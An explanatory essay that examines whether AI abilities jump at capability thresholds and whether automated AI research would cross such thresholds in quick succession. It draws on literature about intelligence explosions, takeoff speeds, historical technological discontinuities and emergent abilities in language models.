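# Capability thresholds in AI and whether recursive improvement would bring them in rapid succession

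## The claim and the four questions it contains

Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more to building their successors. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term broadly, to projects in which people still do almost all of the work as well as those in which AI does all of it, and to feedback loops whose gains quickly fizzle out as well as runaway ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reserve "intelligence explosion" for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less.

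A separate idea is that AI abilities arrive in jumps. A capability threshold is a level of some underlying quantity, such as a model's size, reliability or memory, at which a small gain produces a large change in what the system can do. For example, a plank ten centimetres too short to span a stream is useless as a bridge, but adding twenty centimetres lets people cross.

The claim combines the ideas of capability thresholds and recursive improvement. On this view, today's AI systems lack a few abilities, usually said to be deep reasoning, lasting memory, long planning and abstraction. For each ability, a barrier, meaning a missing method or component, keeps AI systems below a threshold. When researchers find the missing piece, the ability jumps. Once AI systems do the research themselves, each piece they find makes them better researchers, so they find the next one sooner and cross the remaining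 thresholds in rapid succession.

The threshold half of the claim appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. The page answers "Probably." It cites the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees, and the possibility that AI is now held back by weak long-term memory and an inability to keep learning, so that something would "click" once developers fixed them. It also concedes that nobody knows where the thresholds lie or how close current systems are to them. This greatly limits its use as a forecast, since AI might reach the thresholds next year or only after another decade of science.

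### Good's argument

The recursive half is much older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, on principles he did not try to guess. His earlier version of the argument, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), requires only a machine "good enough" for people to put it to work on a better one.

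This argument does not require a threshold in any ability. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is one per cent better than itself. After seventy rounds the latest machine is twice as good as the first, without a jump at any step. Good's definition does include a level of ability, but only as the point at which machines can take over the design work from people.

The claim is weakest at the word "unquestionably", because a machine may always manage to build a better successor while the improvements shrink so fast that the series never gets far. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this an "intelligence fizzle". If an amount of cognitive work w yields an improvement of only log(w), and the system reinvests that improvement, the next result is log(w + log(w)). Starting from w = 100 and using natural logarithms, the successive values are 4.61, 4.65 and 4.65.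 Each step still brings some improvement, but by the third step progress has effectively stopped.

Yudkowsky compares recursive improvement to a pile of uranium, where the reaction dies away if each neutron produces, on average, fewer than one new neutron. In the first human-made critical pile, in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the operators shut the reaction down. A feedback loop therefore has its own threshold, which is how strong the loop must be to sustain itself. This differs from a threshold in memory or planning, but the two are easy to confuse because both produce sudden change.

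Critics of Good have questioned how much intelligence further improvements would yield. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. This is decent evidence against assuming that more input gives proportionally more intelligence. It is less direct evidence about machines that improve their own methods, which is the case Good had in mind.

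### Four questions

To accept the whole claim, a reader has to answer yes four times:

1. Do AI abilities jump at thresholds?
2. Are the remaining barriers few, and separate from one another?
3. Can automated research find and remove them faster than human researchers would?
4. Does each crossing shorten the wait for the next?

The four questions are logically independent, as is clearest from considering worlds in which some answers are yes and others no.

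Progress can accelerate without any thresholds. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think it plausible that AI systems that fully automate AI research could keep accelerating progress through better software on a fixed stock of computing hardware. They note that their analysis does not depend on discontinuous jumps in capability, only on ordinary software improvements that feed back into further improvements. In that scenario, the answers to the third and fourth questions are yes (with "barriers" read as ordinary research problems), and the answer to the first can be no.

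Several abilities can also arrive together without recursion. Eth and Davidson's own example is the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's language models. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, with 175 billion parameters against about 1.5 billion, yet it could hold a coherent dialogue, write working computer code, translate and compose poetry, while GPT-2 mostly rambled. Whether the new abilities were true jumps is open to dispute, but if they were, human researchers crossed several thresholds at once with one increase in scale, without needing an AI system to find improvements.

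The second question gets less attention than the others, though the claim of "rapid succession" depends heavily on it. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, human intelligence may have come from a mix of many factors, each of which had to be good enough before the whole worked. If AI is like that, removing the first several barriers would have little noticeable effect, and removing the last would produce a single large jump. Thresholds would be real, but there would be no succession of crossings. At the other extreme, there might be hundreds of missing pieces, each adding a small gain, and capability would appear to rise smoothly.

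As for the third question, automated research may be very good at overcoming some barriers and poor at others. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a system whose efficiency A depends on two component algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. If the system's total compute is the sum of what the two components use, then 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the components' efficiencies. If the components start out equal and AI improves the second without limit, overall efficiency can at most double, because the first component still needs as much compute as before. They call this a "growth spurt". They think such spurts are likely, since AI will probably help more with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, than with work whose results take many, such as designing a new architecture.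 Someone watching a spurt from inside could easily mistake it for the start of a lasting acceleration.

The answer to the fourth question can be no even if the answers to the other three are yes. Crossing a threshold speeds up recursive improvement only to the extent that the new ability helps with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy, and in their model only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. An AI system might become much better at managing a long building project but no better at finding what it needs to cross the next threshold. The remaining barriers may also be harder to overcome than the earlier ones.

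### Faster crossings and shrinking gaps

People in this debate often draw two conclusions together, but each needs its own argument. The first is that automation makes threshold crossings come faster than they would with human-paced research. The second is that the gaps between crossings, measured in calendar time, keep shrinking.

Suppose four barriers remain and human researchers would need 24 months to overcome each. The figures below are in months and are illustrative, not taken from any forecast.

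| Case | First gap | Second gap | Third gap | Fourth gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-paced research | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 96 |
| Automated, steady pace | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Automated, each gap half the last | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 11.25 |
| Automated, each gap half as long again | 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 20.25 | 48.75 |

Research moves faster than the human pace in all three automated cases, but the gaps shrink in only one. In the last row, everything arrives in about half the time people would have taken, but each wait is longer than the one before because the barriers get harder faster than the automated researchers improve. An observer who has seen only the first gap fall from 24 months to 6 cannot tell which of the three automated rows describes the world.

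*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, from a "speed explosion", in which the design cycle gets shorter. He illustrates the second with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and, later, Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles every two years of a designer's working time, and the designers are programs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the whole infinite series fits inside four years. Physical limits would end the series well before that. Chalmers treats the two explosions as logically independent, and his formal version of Good's argument supports this. It goes from human-level AI to AI beyond any human, and then to AI far beyond any human, with each step "soon after"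 the last. He allows "soon after" to mean within decades, so Good's conclusion can hold even with gaps that long.

Work on automated AI research makes the same distinction. Eth and Davidson first argue that companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today, which would make progress much faster. They then ask whether progress would accelerate further, which depends on whether the feedback loop outweighs diminishing returns. Economists express this balance as a single number, the returns to research effort. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), if the feedback loop does not outweigh diminishing returns, automating it brings an initial speed-up, after which progress may slow again.

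Ord adds that progress can steepen either because each round of the loop brings a bigger improvement or because each round takes less time. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time stays fixed at three months, successors cannot arrive more often than that, but a large enough improvement could carry one successor across two thresholds at once. So the gaps between crossings can shrink for a while even if the loop gets no faster.

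### Training, computing power and the measures of progress

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, using large amounts of data until it performs well. Running the finished model is called inference. Training a leading new model takes about three months, by Forethought's estimate, and is the main delay in the software loop. Adjusting an existing model after its main training takes much less time. A company's capacity for inference determines how many automated researchers it can run at once.

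Both use computing power (compute), and so does a third activity, running experiments. A new idea about memory or planning is of little use until someone has trained a model with it and looked at the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments, and only 10 per cent to the final training runs behind released models. If experiments limit progress, a thousand extra automated researchers may mostly end up waiting for compute. But better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware. By one measure Cunningham and colleagues give, algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

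A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the score is usually the share of tasks that a system solves. The score depends on both the model and its harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, manages its input text and runs it on a task. A model that retains nothing between sessions can resume last week's work if its harness saves notes and adds them to the model's input. Ord counts changes to the harness, which need no new training run, among the ways AI could improve itself.

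Arguments about the pace of AI progress often use two summary measures. The time horizon, published by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, so a one-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI in their estimates but warn that both measures have flaws. Both are difficult to apply to the threshold claim because each combines many abilities into one number, which may hardly change when one ability jumps.

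### What each step requires

Answering the first question requires cases where a small rise in some underlying quantity came with a large rise in an ability, and evidence that the jump was not an artifact of the scoring rule. Thresholds could exist even if the ECI or time-horizon curve is smooth, and a surprising product launch is not enough to show that they do.

Answering the second question requires something close to a list of what present systems lack, along with an explanation of why the list is short and why supplying one item would produce a visible gain while the others were still missing. This may be the hardest step to support with evidence, because nobody knows which changes made human intelligence possible.

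Examples of AI systems quickly writing code or tuning existing methods are relevant to the third question but insufficient. The claim requires AI systems to find new methods that remove barriers, and to find them sooner than people would, counting the time spent on experiments, training runs and failed attempts.

Answering the fourth question requires either a trend across several gaps, rather than one large speed-up, or a well-supported estimate that each crossing improves AI research more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next barrier.

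The claim is true only if every step holds. Someone who gives each step a four in five chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should therefore give the whole claim about two in five (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Rejecting the claim does not rule out rapid progress or danger from AI. Someone who answers no to the first or second question can still expect the smooth software explosion that Eth and Davidson describe, and *If Anyone Builds It* bases its warning about superintelligence on AI continuing to improve, whether or not it crosses thresholds on the way.

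## Arguments that intelligence has thresholds, and the replies

The best-known evidence for thresholds in intelligence comes from human evolution. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts, including a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. The wiring differs somewhat and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but humans have no extra "engineering" module to explain why they reached the Moon and chimpanzees did not. The human brain grew larger and better gradually, over many generations, yet the difference in results became huge quickly on evolution's timescale. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if this can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AI.

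The growth of AI models suggests that a three- or fourfold enlargement, like the one from chimpanzee to human brains, isn't always enough to cross a threshold. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4, about four years later, had 1.8 trillion, according to an unofficial estimate that Yudkowsky and Soares cite. That increase amounts to more than five successive fourfold enlargements. Parameters are not brain volume, and the larger models were much better, but none surpassed its predecessor by as much as humans surpassed chimpanzees. So the evolutionary argument supports the existence of a threshold, but doesn't establish how much growth it takes to reach it.

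### Christiano's reply

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential reply in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to build on one another's knowledge, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for a very long time. When circumstances changed and selection began to favor these skills, they improved quickly. In a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, Christiano writes that evolution "changes continuously on the narrow metric it is optimizing" but can change extremely fast on other metrics. AI developers optimize for usefulness from the start, so he expects it to increase without a comparable jump.

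*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes Christiano's view as "continuous, but fast", meaning that growth keeps getting steeper along a single curve, with no switch to a new one.

His reply depends on two assumptions, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions both. One is that a simple change would have given chimpanzees much more culture, meaning language, imitation and teaching. The essay compares three explanations for why other animals have so little of it, with rough probabilities for which matters most:

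- Culture is of little use to a species with weaker general and social skills (40 per cent).
- Culture would be useful, but evolution does not select for it directly, since a speaker gains nothing without a listener (45 per cent).
- Culture is too complex to acquire until those other skills are in place (15 per cent).

Only the explanation about selection fits Christiano's reply well. If either of the other two explanations is right, general and social skills had to reach a certain level before culture could take off, which is a threshold in the ordinary sense.

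The other assumption is that AI developers will not overlook simple, powerful improvements as evolution did. The essay gives only a 30 per cent chance that they will continually pursue all such improvements. For example, AI researchers once dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the networks' limits. Developers also shape a model's abilities indirectly. They choose a training target, often whatever is easiest to measure, and an automatic process adjusts the model's parameters to meet it. An important ability that the target does not reward could lag for years and then improve quickly, much as culture did in human ancestors.

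This is a good answer to the claim that AI development differs from evolution in the way that matters, but it does not restore the original argument. The rise of humans is a single case, and either a threshold in intelligence or a change in what evolution rewarded would explain it. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI Impacts, 2018) also suggests that humans may owe their success less to cleverer individuals than to cleverer groups, through innovations such as language. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning.

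### Chain reactions

Yudkowsky's uranium pile also shows how a gradual cause can have an abrupt effect. Adding uranium to the pile gradually raises k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, and nothing special happens to any single neutron as k passes one. But n rounds of the reaction multiply the number of neutrons by kⁿ. Over a thousand rounds, a million neutrons fall to about 43 if k is 0.99 and grow to about 21 billion if k is 1.01.

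Culture may have worked in a similar way. Suppose a skill passes from person to person, and each learner copies it correctly with probability p. It then reaches 1/(1 − p) people on average before someone copies it wrongly, which is 10 people at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites experiments by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture becomes much more useful as copying gets more accurate. Slightly better memory or attention could therefore have greatly increased what a group knew.

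The analogy is hard to apply because physicists can measure k, but nobody has identified the corresponding quantity for intelligence. Physicists can also tell when a pile of uranium is approaching the critical point. Below that point, the pile multiplies neutrons from an outside source by a factor of 1/(1 − k), which rises from 10 to 100 as k goes from 0.9 to 0.99. If an AI threshold worked like this, small improvements would bring larger and larger gains as the threshold approached, and someone tracking the right measure could tell it was near.

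Christiano argues more generally that there will probably be a warning. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which should already have had almost as large an effect on the world. Yudkowsky accepts that the worse version will exist but denies that its effect must be nearly as large. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but those prototypes were not simply aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have had far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet.

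Both can be right about different quantities. Designs usually do improve step by step, and what people can do with them sometimes does not.

### The missing piece

If intelligence needs many components at once, the last one added will appear to be responsible for all of it, much as fitting a missing fuel pump makes a car run even though the pump is only a small part of the car. *If Anyone Builds It* calls this last component the "missing piece" and suggests that it could be any of a dozen factors, such as long-term memory. The AI of the company that added it would then pull ahead of the rest.

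The usual reply is that people can fill in whatever the AI lacks. An animal has to survive on its own abilities, but a person can keep notes for a model with a poor memory. The model is therefore useful before its memory improves, and the improvement adds less value than it would if the model had been useless until then.

AI Impacts makes this reply too, but notes an exception. A computer may react far faster than any driver, but if it cannot steer safely, nobody can combine its speed with a human's steering. Similarly, an AI system might be able to run experiments but need a person to choose each one, which would limit the research to that person's pace. A small improvement in the system's judgement could then make the research much faster, if it meant the person was no longer needed.

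Economic incentives may also smooth the effect of a threshold. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the better gun would also cost far more. The argument works only if developers know where the threshold is, since they can't direct extra money at an ability whose importance they haven't recognised.

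The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a version of the missing-piece argument in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014). If programmers lack one key insight for a long time while everything else improves, their AI might leap from below human level to far above it once they find that insight. Bostrom describes a system with two parts, one using specialised methods and the other general reasoning. As long as the specialised methods give better answers, improvements in general reasoning have no visible effect. Once general reasoning overtakes them, the whole system starts improving as fast as its general reasoning does.

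AI Impacts considers a similar argument, that intelligence might rest on one simple algorithm. It replies that people have discovered many simple and valuable things and that large jumps in technology are rare. History can help show how rare these jumps are.

### Jumps in past technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. The researchers measured each jump by how many years it was ahead of the earlier trend. In their example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The increase of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only 5 years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-established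 trend.

They found jumps of at least 10 years in 20 of the 38 trends, and large ones in 15. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust. Six of these events appear below.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
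| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 |

Some of these are good examples of thresholds. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed made no difference to the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. If the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had had that range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. By 1919, aircraft could cross at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Similarly, a ballistic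 missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Grace notes that anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted that jump. No such threshold explains the *Great Eastern*, which seems to have been built mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it a good idea.

Grace also found that jumps tend to come with a change in the pace of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. After the discovery of the new family of superconductors in 1986, the record temperature rose from around 30 kelvin to over 90 the next year and around 125 by 1988. So several advances can come in quick succession because one discovery opens up a new area, without any of them helping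 to find the next.

The 38 trends are a starting point for estimating how often to expect jumps in AI. Twelve of them, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. That rate is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2019) deliberately chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps. It drew on around ninety suggestions, gathered partly by offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guesses that a third of these, or 4 in 50, would qualify as large and robust, and thinks even that may be too high.

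There are also reasons why the historical rate might be too low for AI. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that AI has an unusual combination of exponentially growing compute and designs that researchers only partly understand. A fairer comparison would be with other fields where a key resource was rapidly getting cheaper, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing. The method can also miss sudden progress, because AI Impacts does not count it as a jump when a measure stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once. Bostrom's long-delayed insight would therefore count only if it carried AI well beyond the old trend.

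Only two of the trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network celebrated for its 2012 advance in image recognition, was only a few years ahead, though the researchers had just two years of earlier results to compare it with. Because both trends measure narrow skills, they are weak evidence about AI as a whole.

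### A few large steps or many small ones

The history of AI offers more direct evidence. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which discoveries were responsible. They measured compute-equivalent gain, which is tenfold if a new method matches the old method's performance with a tenth of the compute.

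The researchers started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and removed one improvement at a time to measure how much more compute training then needed. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, and including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Adding other studies' estimates for changes the researchers had not tested still left the total gain at small scale below a factor of 100.

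Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. At a modest level of performance it was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, and at a higher level 29 times. Extrapolating to the much larger training runs of 2023, they arrived at the following breakdown:

| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 |
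| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 |
| Other improvements, including "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network at a time | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. The Transformer then accounts for 72 per cent of the total, and the Transformer and the better balance together account for 88 per cent. The total is still about 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000. The gap could be due to better data, errors in the extrapolation or many small innovations that the study missed.

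The Transformer, introduced in 2017, seems to have mattered far more than any other discovery, which fits the idea that progress depends on removing a few barriers. But its advantage over the LSTM grew gradually, as developers used more compute for training. A single discovery can therefore produce years of smooth improvement, so a smooth curve does not show that progress came from many small ideas. These figures also measure the compute needed to train to a given level of performance, so they cannot show whether abilities such as planning or abstraction jumped.

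The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured trend becomes a large one at 2023 scale. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study also included no experiments on training data and stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this later change had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute.

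If the best algorithms need large amounts of compute, the effect of a discovery depends on how much compute is available when it is made. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose a discovery raises A from 10 to 100. If T is 20, capability only doubles, from 200 to 400. If the same discovery comes later, when T is 100, capability rises tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. This supports Bostrom's point that a delayed insight can cause a larger leap. In the same model, if T stayed fixed at 100, raising A above 100 would not increase capability, which would be a serious obstacle to a software intelligence explosion.

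Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing, which made those methods worth looking for. With compute fixed, they might find others. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that any such search would be difficult in practice, because a method can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test and still be the best one at full scale. An automated laboratory that screened thousands of ideas on small models could therefore discard a method as important as the Transformer.

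## How to tell a real jump from an effect of measurement

Language models seem to offer many examples of jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and lists dozens of cases. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

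In one of these cases, a lack of scale was easy to mistake for a flaw in the model's design. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 could not beat chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design changes they had proposed.

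A score can also rise suddenly when the ability behind it does not. The table lists five checks and the explanation each can rule out.

| Check | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Score the same answers with a smoother metric | A scoring rule that gives no credit for partial progress |
| Use more test questions and more model sizes | Low scores that a small test records as zero, or a gap between the models tested |
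| Repeat the training with other random seeds | One lucky or unlucky training run |
| Plot the score against training loss instead of size | Differences in how much data the models saw |
| Look at a broad index | A gain confined to one kind of test |

### Changing the metric and enlarging the test

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps come from the scoring rule. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it gets each token right with probability p, and an answer needs L correct tokens, the chance of a fully correct answer is roughly pᴸ. This assumes that mistakes are independent, which the researchers admit is not true.

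The same formula applies to any task whose steps must all be right. For a task with 30 steps, it gives these results:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all 30 are right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.98 | 55% | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |

Someone who counts only finished tasks sees a model go from nearly useless to fairly good. Someone who counts wrong steps sees steady improvement.

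Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the idea on GPT-3 and its relatives, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the whole answer had to be right, scores on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When they scored the same answers by the number of tokens that would need changing, performance improved smoothly. They also produced jumps deliberately, using networks that got gradually better at recognising handwritten characters. Giving credit only when every image in a group was right produced a curve much like the published examples of emergence.

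BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, supplied many of the original cases of claimed emergent abilities. More than 92 per cent of the abilities claimed on it appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. This suggests that the scoring may have produced the apparent jumps, though the evidence would be weaker if most of the tests used those two rules anyway.

Small tests create a similar illusion. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every model in the GPT-3 family scored above chance. That family also had only four publicly available sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so a gradual rise between the two would have looked like a jump. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tests, about 40 metrics and about 10 families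 of models, which gives some 88,000 combinations, and a few of these could show a jump by chance.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the wording of the prompt and removing any worked examples from it. If a jump appears only with one style of prompt, the model may have learned to understand the prompt and little else.

A smoother metric can be misleading. Schaeffer and colleagues made some of the jumps disappear by using the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth (lower is better). But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that this score can improve while a model learns no answers. A model that gives each of four options a 25 per cent chance scores 0.75. If a model starts out confident in wrong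 answers and moves towards these equal probabilities, its score will improve towards 0.75, and its curve will look like smooth progress.

Wei and his co-authors had anticipated part of the criticism. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models got better at predicting the right answer as they grew, even while their scores stayed flat. They thought all-or-nothing scoring could not fully explain the jumps, because many of their examples were classification tasks with no long answer to get right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing as well. They claim only that some of the reported cases of emergence are effects of measurement, and leave open whether others are real.

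### Smooth skill, sudden usefulness

One of two reasonable readings of the 30-step example is that nothing sudden happened. On this reading, the skill is getting each step right, which improved from 90 to 99 per cent, and multiplication over 30 steps turned that small difference into a jump. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) states as a theorem that a pass mark can turn arbitrarily small changes in the underlying score into a jump.

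On the other reading, what matters is whether the system finishes the task. A person who needs a working program, a valid proof or a completed experiment gets little from a system that succeeds 4% of the time and a great deal from one that succeeds 75% of the time. That difference in reliability is a capability threshold for that person, whichever metric researchers use.

The second reading is right about usefulness, but it supports the claim about rapid succession less than it might seem to. A threshold of this kind can exist without a barrier. If existing methods are steadily reducing the error rate, nobody has to find a missing component, and anyone who measures that rate can see the threshold coming. *Finite Certificates* gives a formula for how far off it is. If errors on each part of a task fall in proportion to λ^(−α), where λ is the scale of the model, a task with k parts needs about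 k^(1/α) times the scale of a one-part task to reach the same score. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the scale halves the errors, and a 30-part task needs about 900 times the scale.

The threshold also becomes less sharp when someone can check the results of several attempts. At 90 per cent accuracy per step, ten independent attempts at the 30-step task give a 35 per cent chance of at least one success. That helps a programmer who can run each attempt and see whether it works, but not someone who cannot tell which answer is right.

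### Jumps that survive a change of metric

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have found sharp changes in continuous metrics, in performance on single examples and in models' internal representations during training. But the same review says it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

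The clearest examples of real jumps happen within a single training run. One is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and then, sometimes long afterwards, goes from chance to near-perfect accuracy on new ones. Another is the appearance of induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They let a model continue a pattern that appears only in its prompt.

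In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how such abilities appear in the Pythia models, a public series with saved copies from throughout training. They compared ten versions of each size that differed in their random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters. On a task that required repeating part of a sequence, the probability that a model gave to the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. For most of training, those copies were 1,000 steps apart, out of 143,000 steps in total. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

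The jump came when some parts of each model began to attend to the previous token and others to the token that needed copying. When the researchers put the attention patterns from just after the jump into the copy of the model from just before it, most of the ability appeared at once.

This is a small-scale example of a barrier. The model had nearly everything it needed, and its ability jumped once it gained the missing part. The ability also required several parts working together, much as in the missing-piece argument about human intelligence. But the model gained the missing part through ordinary training, without anyone having to invent it, and the tasks and models were tiny. The experiment shows that thresholds of this kind exist, but not that planning or abstraction has one.

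### Repeating the training

Random seeds can also make a gradual change look like a sudden one. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The split remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of the worst error in each answer, so the scoring rule was not its only cause.

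The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models got larger. A chart with one model at each size hides this and shows a jump wherever the models happen to switch from the unsuccessful group to the successful one. On a related counting task, some seeds gave a sudden rise and others a nearly straight line. At a size where half of all runs succeed, two laboratories could follow the same recipe and disagree about whether the ability exists.

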